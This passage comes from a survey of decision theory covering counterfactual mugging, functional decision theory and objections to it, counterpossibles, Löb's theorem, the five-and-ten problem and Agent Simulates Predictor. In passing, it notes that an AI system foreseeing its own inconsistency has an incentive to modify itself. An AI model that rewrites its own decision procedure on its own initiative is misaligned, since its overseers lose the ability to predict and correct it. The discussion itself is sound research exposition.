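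Neal's simulation argument lets a causalist justify paying in the original case. If you might be a simulation that Omega runs to make its prediction, the real coin may have landed heads, and your paying would then cause Omega to hand over $10,000. If your credence that you are the simulation is above 1 in 101, paying has the higher expected value. Cooper and colleagues generalise this reasoning. They prove that in a wide class of problems, CDT combined with suitable credences about who and where one is permits the policy that would have been best in advance, though it may permit others too. They also show that this can fail when other parts of the situation depend discontinuously on the agent's policy, so that a tiny change in the policy produces a jump. In the mugging, this approach makes paying sensible by changing the problem, because an agent who thinks it may be simulated no longer knows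 how the coin landed.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A commenter on Nesov's post presents it as common sense that if you want to be the sort of person who does X given Y, then when Y happens you had better do X. But a reason to have a disposition is not always a reason to act on it. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will give you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day that will make you briefly ill. You get the money for the intention, whether or not you later drink the toxin. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the next afternoon you seem to have no reason to drink.

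Defenders of paying answer that an agent who rejects premise 3 will be in conflict with itself. Nesov mentions a contract under which you lose $1,000 if you fail to pay Omega. Before the toss, an agent who knew that it would otherwise refuse should be willing to spend almost $4,950 on such a contract. An agent who would pay Omega anyway doesn't need one. Since only agents who lack the disposition to pay bear this cost, it again supports premise 2 but adds no support for premise 3.

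The mugging is a stronger argument for building a machine that pays than for the claim that paying is rational. Someone designing a machine before any coin has been tossed needs only premise 2 to justify building one that pays. LessWrong gives this as a motive for the updateless theory, since an AI system that foresees its own inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. Someone already standing in front of Omega, whom nobody designed to pay, needs premise 3 as well.

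*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people find the advice to pay absurd because it is labelled as decision theory. The post prefers to call paying a kind of cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. This explains some intuitions. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines that, while you are away, your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and buys it for you. The ticket loses and Bob asks for his $100 back. Many people would pay him, but they have a friendship to keep up and may want Bob to do the same again. Nesov's case excludes both reasons, as well as any promise by your past self, who had never heard of Omega.

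Even premise 1 is open to doubt. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) examines where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. They are the credences of someone who has heard about the coin but not how it landed. You were never in that position, since Omega told you both things at once. On your current credences, tails is certain and paying loses $100. An updateless agent would also refuse if it started with a credence above about 99% that this coin would land tails.

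Credences about other predictors matter as well. Another commenter invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and asks for nothing. Let p be your initial credence that you will meet No-mega, and 1 − p that you will meet Omega. Then

a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p)
a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p

and paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If you initially thought the two equally likely, you should refuse. The natural reply is that you have met Omega, so No-mega no longer matters. But an updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on those grounds, any more than it can dismiss heads because the coin landed tails. It has to say that No-mega was always less likely than Omega, or that some further predictor who rewards payers cancels No-mega out. Either claim may be true, but choosing policies in advance does not show that it is.

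The advice to choose the best policy in advance is therefore incomplete until someone says in advance of what. Cooper and colleagues point out that even the causalist's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on this. A causalist will commit to one-boxing only from a standpoint before the predictor examines her, so if the predictor bases its forecast on her DNA at birth, she would choose both boxes from any moment of her life. Dai's theory uses the standpoint of the agent's initial credences, but this leaves open what those credences should be. One half is the familiar answer for a coin, but when a mathematical fact replaces the coin, as in a later section, it is hard to say what the agent should have believed before working the fact out.

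## Functional decision theory and the objections to it

Functional decision theory (FDT) combines two ideas from the previous section: that a choice is the result of a calculation, and that an agent should compare its options using its initial credences. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out the theory for philosophers and argues that agents who follow it do better than those who follow EDT or CDT. Critics object that FDT sometimes gives terrible advice, and that nobody can say what it advises.

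### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky's two calculators from the previous section give the same answer, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. This dependence can also be causal, as when a scribe copies down the display of a calculator in Paris and would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence doesn't produce it, so if the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

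On this view a person making a choice also computes a function, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Her exact copy computes the same function, and a good predictor has a model of it. An agent that follows FDT evaluates each act much as in timeless decision theory, by supposing that its function returns that act. It chooses the one with, in the words of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper.)

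Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as two versions of one formula:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's initial credences, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for the agent's observations, V for the utility of the outcome and E for expected value. The operator "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged.

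A causalist sets the variable for her physical act. A follower of FDT sets the variable for what her decision function returns, so the forecasts that depend on it change as well. The formulas also treat observations differently. A causalist conditions her credences on x, while a follower of FDT keeps her initial credences and uses x only to determine which variable to set. FDT is therefore updateless. Unlike timeless decision theory, it favours paying in the counterfactual mugging. (FDT appears on both sides of its own formula, but this is harmless. An agent can have a variable for the result of its calculation without yet knowing the result.)

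In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent sets FDT(P, G) to a whole policy and then looks up the act for x. Dai had made the same change in UDT 1.1. Yudkowsky and Soares thought it mattered only in problems with several agents, and *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) gives an example. A thousand identical agents who can't communicate each see a different serial number. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If anybody volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million, while volunteers get nothing. Without the change, loops believes, nobody volunteers, because each agent treats the others as independent. With it, the best policies have exactly one agent volunteer, chosen by serial number. Such a policy is worth almost $999,000 to an agent who hasn't yet seen its number. There are a thousand of these policies, all equally good, and Yudkowsky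 and Soares give no rule for breaking the tie. Whichever policy the agents follow, one of them will pay $1 after learning from its number that it will get nothing in return.

### One rule for four problems

The four problems below differ in what changes when the agent imagines its function returning something else.

| Problem | What changes with the function's output | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
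| Newcomb's problem | the act and the forecast | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | the act only | abstain | smoke | smoke |
| Death in Damascus, with a cost for fleeing | the act and Death's appointment book | stay | unstable | stay |
| XOR blackmail | the response to a letter, and whether the letter comes | pay | refuse | refuse |

Gibbard and Harper had argued that nobody can consistently take one box and also smoke, because in both cases something beyond the agent's influence fixes the large prize. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, however early she got the chance. So the two cases differ even by her own standards. In Death in Damascus, a follower of FDT accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the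 cost of a camel, but she would pay $1 for a coin whose toss Death can't predict.

XOR blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, is the case against EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on most. ("XOR" is a programmer's term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor also forecasts how the homeowner would respond to a certain letter, and sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

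1. The rumour is false, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. The rumour is true, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this arrangement, and it has just arrived. Assume that the predictor never makes a mistake. If the homeowner pays, she has no termites, and if she refuses, she has them. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, and she pays. But her payment does nothing to termites. It is only that people who would pay get the letter when their houses are sound, and people who would refuse get it when their houses are infested. If the rumour has a probability p of being true, the average losses are

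1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) for people who would pay
1,000,000p for people who would refuse

FDT compares these two amounts and favours refusing. CDT favours refusing because the termites are already there or not.

Eells's tickle defence doesn't help here, since an evidentialist with perfect knowledge of her own desires will still pay. A ratifiability test doesn't stop her either, because she will pay even if she already knows that she is going to. But she pays because she conditions on the letter. Before it arrived, she would have agreed that refusing is the cheaper policy, so an updateless evidentialist would refuse. The case therefore counts against updating at least as much as against EDT.

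### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives the best-known counterexample to FDT. You must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, predicted your choice by running a simulation of you. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left the box empty if she predicted Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

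CDT and EDT both favour paying the $100. FDT favours Left because, if your function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100.

MacAskill thinks that any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what every act would bring about should choose the act with the best result. FDT violates this principle because it sometimes recommends that such an agent choose an act with a worse result. He considers this recommendation much worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends.

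Defenders answer that you should judge the policy. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars. If your policy is to take Left even when you see a bomb, you will face one only when the predictor errs, so your average loss is D/10²⁴. If your policy is to take Right, you almost always lose $100. Left is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶, and people accept far greater risks of death whenever they drive across town to save $100. All this is true, but the average is low because it includes the cases in which the predictor was right, and you can see the bomb, so you know that yours isn't one of them.

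FDT has this problem only if the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb. If the simulated you saw neither a bomb nor a note, your response to them had no influence on the forecast, and FDT can favour Right. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* rules this out by stipulating that the prediction was about exactly this situation. Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), where he argues that the note could carry no information about the bomb if the predictor had to write it before running the simulation.

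Another defence denies that you know you will burn. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) reports in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that many functional decision theorists say you might be the simulation in Newcomb's problem. The argument is even stronger in Bomb, because if you are disposed to take Left, your simulated self always sees a bomb, while your real self sees one only once in a trillion trillion cases. When you see a bomb, you should therefore be almost certain that you are the simulation, in which case taking Left saves the real you $100. But MacAskill rules this out by stipulating that you are certain of the outcome. Even if the defence worked, it would be no reason to prefer FDT, because a causalist could use it too, as Neal does in Newcomb's problem.

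### A cheap blackmailer and a reluctant father

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions. They rejected it, and in 2018 he published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. (*Cheating Death in Damascus*, the companion paper by Levinstein and Soares, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.)

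Schwarz imagines that a blackmailer knows of an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is very good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT favours refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options. He calls the advice insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgment right from neutral premises.

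FDT favours refusing blackmail only if the blackmailer rarely threatens people who would refuse. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, she demands $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, they lose $900 on average while payers lose $1,000, so refusing is better. Above 0.1%, paying is better. In Schwarz's case the demand is $1, so if ruin also costs $1,000,000, FDT favours refusing only if she threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. This makes the theory less reckless than it sounds, though a refuser she threatens by mistake still bears the full loss.

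Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents achieve more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on which cases one counts. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, and FDT agents come out ahead only if one also counts the threats they never receive. An engineer designing an agent should count those threats, but she could get the same benefit by building a causalist who is too proud to submit even when refusing would ruin him, or one who cares about his twin's prison sentence as much as his own. Schwarz would build the second. This solution is cruder than FDT, since an agent who cares about everyone will also stay silent for a stranger who is about to betray him.

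He also describes a case where he thinks FDT agents do worse. A man who follows FDT is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 10, and never existing 0. If FDT returned "no children", his father would probably have had none, so suppose the man would then have only a 5% chance of existing. On FDT, having no children is therefore worth 5 and having them is worth 10. So he has children and is miserable, although he could have been happy without them.

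A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that the father must have had the same reason to reproduce, as must the grandfather, and so on without end. Schwarz replies that his cases are possible because none of them assumes perfect correlation. The case also exposes a gap in the test of "utility achieved", because Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether to use the average or the total when a choice affects who exists. Suppose nobody before the first member of a family faced this choice. If the family are causalists, there is one life worth 100 and the line ends. If they follow FDT, there may be many generations of lives worth 10. The average favours CDT, but the total favours FDT once there are more than ten generations.

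### When two processes run the same algorithm

*Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full version of FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact of the matter. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which computes the answer and then negates it. If it means "positive", both calculators run the same algorithm. In his view, the physical facts don't determine which description is correct, so they can't determine whether a predictor ran your algorithm either.

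If any interpretation of a physical process were allowed, too many processes would count as computing an agent's decision function. Some process in the US economy might happen to have the same structure as that function. An agent who supposed that its function returned something else would then have to suppose that the economy was different too, even though the economy has nothing to do with taking a box.

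A predictor may not need to use your algorithm. She might go by nationality, for example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT favours two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this. But MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

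He develops the point with a series of cases. Suppose a physical process, something like the lesion, both disposes people to take one box and puts money in it. This is a mere correlation, so FDT favours taking both boxes. Now suppose the process works through somebody who inspects it, sees that it will make you a one-boxer, and fills the box for that reason. FDT presumably favours taking one box here, because this person is predicting you. Between these cases are others in which the observer understands slightly less of what he is doing, so somewhere in the series a tiny physical change reverses FDT's advice.

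A theory can reasonably reverse its recommendation when a case changes slightly. EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but at that point it rates the two options almost equally. In MacAskill's series, where reliability stays at 99%, two-boxing under FDT goes from being $1,000 better than one-boxing to being $979,000 worse. A defender of FDT could avoid such a jump by treating subjunctive dependence as a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a less accurate model weakens the dependence, but they give no way to measure how much of a correlation is due to it.

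### Supposing the impossible

If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so by logical necessity. The conditional "if it had returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would have been empty" is therefore a counterpossible, meaning that its "if" part could not have been true. FDT needs such conditionals to evaluate every option except the one the agent will take.

The standard account of conditionals, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, does not help. On that account, a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its "if" part is true. If there are no such worlds, the conditional counts as true. It would then be true both that the opaque box would have been empty and that it would have been full, so FDT could not rank the options. According to Schwarz, mathematical practice gives the same result. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians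 suppose something false and accept whatever follows, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the box would contain a round square.

When MacAskill tries to imagine an impossible world that is otherwise like ours, one in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he has to change the rest of mathematics and then the laws of physics that depend on it. The resulting world has no atoms, and so no people who could gain anything from taking a box.

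Schwarz also raises two technical worries. First, an agent who supposes that its function returned a different output should presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the function didn't return that output, so the agent's credences are no longer probabilities in the ordinary sense. Second, it is unclear whether the agent may hold fixed the acts that FDT returns in other problems. If it may not, the agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

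Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can reason about the twin prime conjecture being false, even though its falsehood may well be impossible, and that an FDT agent needs only a few such suppositions, mostly about what predictors would have done. Their formula takes the graph G as given, just as CDT takes a causal graph as given. But Pearl showed how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The comparison with mathematicians is also imperfect, because an agent who has worked out what its function returns can't treat other outputs as possible in the way that someone unsure about a conjecture can treat both answers as possible.

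An agent might try to avoid counterpossibles by asking what would happen if it used a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares found that this doesn't help, because the predictor modelled the function the agent actually has. The agent would have to imagine that the predictor treated the old function as if it behaved like the new one, which is again an impossible supposition. Schwarz wonders why the agent can't suppose instead that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. This is an ordinary possibility, and if the agent had been that way all along, the predictor would have noticed. His suggestion works well for predictors who examine the agent, but less well for the two prisoners, since supposing that one prisoner had a different character gives no obvious reason to suppose that the other did too.

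In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek separates the problem of counterpossibles from complaints about FDT's strange advice and focuses on counterpossibles. The two problems are independent. A perfect theory of counterpossibles would not make the advice to take Left and burn more acceptable to anyone, and someone content to take Left would still need a reason to think that the box would have been empty.

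Jessica Taylor (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that nobody will produce such a theory. Her title alludes to the fable in which the mice agree that somebody should hang a bell on the cat. She holds that the problem is philosophical as well as difficult, and in her opinion it isn't even well posed. FDT needs facts about what would be true if a program returned something it doesn't return. She thinks there are no such facts, and that nobody can therefore adequately formalise FDT.

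To make the question exact, Taylor assumes a consistent mathematical theory T that can prove the output of any program that finishes. Suppose the agent's program returns "one box". Then T proves this, along with the fact that a program returns only one output for a given input. Adding the assumption that this program returns "both boxes" therefore produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows. To get a useful answer, one would first have to delete part of T, and nothing in T determines which part. Taylor limits her conclusion to Yudkowsky and Soares's formula and does not extend it to timeless or updateless decision theory, or to a version of EDT that conditions on logical facts.

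A comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* suggests why ignoring the answer to a sum is harder than ignoring the result of a coin toss. Someone who thinks other possible worlds are real can say that an updateless agent cares about the people in them, including those who saw the coin land the other way. It is much less clear what the agent could care about when the alternative is a different answer to a sum.

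### The 2026 exchange

Bentham's Bulldog's title combines two complaints, that FDT has no determinate content and that it gives bad advice. They are in tension, because if the theory's content is indeterminate, nobody can show that it favours Left in Bomb. A critic can make both only by arguing that every way of filling in the theory gives bad advice in some case.

Bentham's Bulldog, like MacAskill, objects that it is hard to say when two algorithms are the same. He also insists that decision theories are about which choices are wise, not about which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. One reply on LessWrong accuses him of winning the argument by definition. The accusation has some merit, since on his definition the wealth of FDT agents is no evidence for FDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a theory of rational choice, so he is entitled to judge it as one.

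Armstrong's post is a reply to him. Armstrong agrees that the original theory is underdefined and offers a "pragmatic" version, p-FDT, which does without a general account of sameness. An agent starts with the acts that CDT would choose for each observation. It then looks for other processes whose behaviour matches its own once it relabels the inputs and outputs. If f is the agent's function and g is the other process, a match is a relabelling φ such that

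g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for the inputs that matter. The agent works out how much it could gain by changing its own function, given that the other process would change to match. If it finds no match that it can exploit, it follows CDT.

MacAskill's calculators are then easy to handle, because one relabelling adds or removes the minus sign. The agent doesn't need to know what the sign means abroad. The US economy isn't a problem either, because nobody has found a match with it that an agent could understand and use.

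Armstrong accepts the sudden switch, and says there is more than one. p-FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, and usually also if she is a shrewd human judge of people. If she runs a full simulation, it recommends taking one box. If the agent can tell whether it is in the simulation, it should take one box there and both in reality, and collect $1,001,000. On this account the advice changes when the agent gains or loses something it can exploit, which is a better explanation than Yudkowsky and Soares had. But Armstrong expects the shrewd human to predict correctly that the agent will take both boxes, so the agent gets only $1,000, even though the theory was supposed to make its followers rich.

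The new version also mostly moves the problem of counterpossibles instead of solving it. The agent's function returns only one act for the observation it has made, so the agent cannot observe whether the other process would have changed along with a different act. Armstrong relies on ordinary methods for deciding when two processes compute the same thing, from formal checks to common sense, and stops the agent from reasoning far enough to reach a contradiction. He admits that this may depend partly on human judgment. Two agents may also rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches, so the proposal, though sensible as engineering, no longer gives a single standard of rational choice for everyone. Armstrong also describes a case where it fails, in which Omega rewards the agent for choosing its second-best function.

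Armstrong compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and charge $100 to restore it. She loses money if the company refuses to pay, so she attacks only companies that she expects to pay. "Right" corresponds to paying and "Left" to refusing. A company that always refuses is almost never attacked, but once in a trillion trillion times she misjudges one and it loses its data. Armstrong regards this loss as a consequence of following a good policy, and compares it with turning down an insultingly low offer in a bargaining game. His only addition to MacAskill's story is the money the extortionist loses when a company refuses, which gives her a reason to leave refusers alone.

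The analogy makes the policy much easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the company should still refuse after the attack if nobody will ever attack it again. Armstrong doubts that the word "rational" settles whether to judge the policy or the single decision. A commenter on his post proposes a compromise in which FDT describes the rational policy, CDT describes the rational decision in a given situation, and a rational policy sometimes requires an irrational decision. Yudkowsky and Soares could not accept this, because they hold that an agent who can see the million dollars in a glass box should, at that moment, leave the other $1,000 behind.

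## Agents that are uncertain about logic and about their own reasoning

Under FDT, an agent considers what would happen if its decision function returned one act or another. But if the agent is a program that knows its own code, which act the function returns already follows from what the agent knows, and it just hasn't done the calculation. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty. EDT, CDT and FDT are all stated in terms of ordinary probabilities, which can't represent it.

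### Why probability assumes that you know all the consequences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case you have to look at the coin to find out. Or you might be unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even and you haven't worked that out, which you can do just by thinking.

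Probability theory handles only the first kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose it is true. Since B is a truth of arithmetic, every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies it. The theory therefore requires you to be as confident about the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if you have never calculated it. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

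One could suspend the law until somebody proves the implication, but then one needs another rule for setting credences in the meantime. Conditioning on each theorem as it is proved doesn't work well, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can compute credences that respect all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. The agent therefore starts with no correct hypothesis, and its credences swing back and forth as it learns new theorems. Anyone who has worked out more consequences than the agent can also sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose.

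Knowing every consequence doesn't help a program choose, either. Suppose a program lives in a deterministic world, knows its own code and will in fact take option A. It can deduce that it won't take B, so its credence in B is 0, and calculating B's value under EDT requires dividing by zero. Adding a little randomness makes the value defined but not sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. EDT ranks the better action lower because taking it would be evidence that the agent was damaged and would then pay a lot to have itself reset.

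### Löb's theorem

Some researchers avoided these difficulties by studying agents that use proofs instead of probabilities. Such an agent tries to prove what each of its actions would lead to, usually in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 has odd consequences for these agents.

Suppose PA proves the conditional "if PA proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P itself. This is surprising because it seems that anyone who trusts PA could accept the conditional for every P, yet PA proves it only for statements that it already proves. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 invitation to mathematicians, notes that when P is a contradiction, the theorem implies that if PA proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

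The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too.
2. If S is provable, PA also proves that it is, because PA can check proofs.
3. So P is provable, and by the conditional we started with, P is true.
4. We have shown that if S is provable, then P. That is what S states, so S is provable.
5. By steps 1 to 3, P is provable as well.

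A real program can search only proofs up to some length. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for such bounded searches, assuming that PA can verify a proof of length n with another proof whose length is proportional to n. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives the same result from a weaker assumption, which allows the second proof's length to grow as any polynomial in n. Limiting an agent's search therefore does not reliably protect it from arguments of this kind when the limit is high enough.

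### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its very simple world, which pays whatever the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant give it the following program:

1. Search for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
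3. Otherwise, take the $10.

It looks as if the agent will take the $10, since there should be no proof that the $5 is better. But let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent can reason like this:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then, given enough time, my search finds a proof in which x is greater than y.
2. So I take the $5 and get $5, which makes the first half of P true.
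3. I don't take the $10. In logic, a conditional whose "if" part is false is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, then P is true.
5. I have just proved step 4 from my own code. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The statement it proved, "if I take the $10, I get nothing", is true because the agent never takes the $10, so thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

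*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a textbook agent of this sort isn't really maximising anything, because it is hard-coded to look for a proof of one odd statement and act when it finds one. This is a fair complaint about the simplest version. A more sensible agent would look for any proofs about what its actions lead to, then take the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is very short.

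But one can make the honest proof longer. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, by Vladimir Slepnev, adds a long and pointless calculation that the world performs before it pays the $10. An honest proof has to follow this calculation to the end, but a spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never takes the $10. An agent that looks at short proofs first may then find the spurious one first. Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing this problem, also notes that if the calculation ended in a payment of $0, the agent might make the right choice for the wrong reason.

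Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to keep turning down $10 notes. They think the problem matters because people easily choose the larger sum, yet nobody has satisfactorily explained what it means to ask what would happen if someone took the smaller one.

### What the repairs cost

One repair, the "chicken rule", has the agent first look for a proof that it won't take some action and, if it finds one, take that action immediately. As long as the agent's axioms are consistent, no such proof can exist, so the spurious proof, which needed one, fails. The agent can then no longer rule out an action merely by predicting that it won't choose it. But if its axioms turn out to be inconsistent, it will do something absurd. Troll Bridge, discussed below, is built around this weakness.

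Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that does not need the rule. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves that some action leads to it, and it takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. Suppose PA proved that the agent would not take the $5. Then PA would also prove "if I take the $5, I get $10", since anything follows from a falsehood. The agent might then take the $5, contradicting the proof. Since PA is consistent, it does not prove that the agent won't take the $5, and the agent takes the $10.

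This procedure works only when the agent evaluates its own choices. Suppose the agent must find the best action for a program that always returns "Low", where "High" yields 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program never returns "Medium", so it also proves that if the program returned "Medium", it would get 3. The procedure may therefore recommend "Medium". The procedure also needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists. It gives no useful results when the outcome depends on chance or when PA is too weak to settle it.

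Another proposal, in *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, has the agent reason about copies of itself. The agent numbers its decisions and, for each available action, imagines a copy that behaves exactly as it does, except that the copy takes that action at once at this numbered decision. It then picks the action whose copy provably does best. No copy does anything its own code rules out, so the spurious proof disappears. But according to a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, such solutions separate the decision process from everything else. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent would replace its own program with one that leaves the money, while its twin went on running the old program. The proposal therefore avoids spurious proofs by returning to something very like CDT.

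Finally, the agent can occasionally choose at random, so that it learns from experience what its less attractive options do. But some of those options may be disastrous, and random acts can have different consequences from deliberate ones. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A policy of stealing would cost the agent the job, but a rare random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it. An agent that learned only from its random thefts would conclude that stealing is worthwhile.

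### When the agent can outthink the predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher raised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Slepnev published it on LessWrong in 2011, and it is now known as Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the opaque box is full. Either way, the agent then gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out from the agent's code that the agent will reason like this and take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a simpler agent that couldn't have run the simulation might have got $1 million.

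*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise by giving each side a different advantage. One side uses Peano arithmetic (PA) and can examine proofs of any length. The other can examine only proofs up to a fixed length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything PA proves about numbers is true.

| Agent's proofs | Predictor's proofs | Agent takes | Agent gets |
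|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited length | PA, any length | one box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, any length | ZFC, limited length | both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can prove that the predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. It therefore finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and no proof that anything pays more. In the second row, the agent can learn the forecast by tracing the predictor's whole search. But PA does not prove that everything ZFC proves is true, so the agent has no reason to regard the forecast as reliable.

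A commenter on the post argues that taking both boxes may be right if one can't be sure that the predictor's axioms are consistent. That may justify the agent's choice in this model. But the commenter still worries that the agent proves one-boxing would pay nothing without also proving that it would pay $1 million.

The problem resembles Newcomb's problem with glass boxes, except that the agent learns the contents by calculating instead of looking. In the glass-box version, an updateless agent can rely on the credences it had before looking. Here, the agent's earlier credences don't help if they are ordinary probabilities, because the forecast follows logically from the predictor's code and ordinary probabilities reflect it from the start.

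Soares and Fallenstein describe another game of Slepnev's, in which greater predictive power hurts the player who has it. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars; otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and writes 9. The agent foresees the 9, so its best option is to write 1. The human wins $9 and the agent wins $1, even though the human can't predict the agent in any detail.

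### A mugging over a digit of pi

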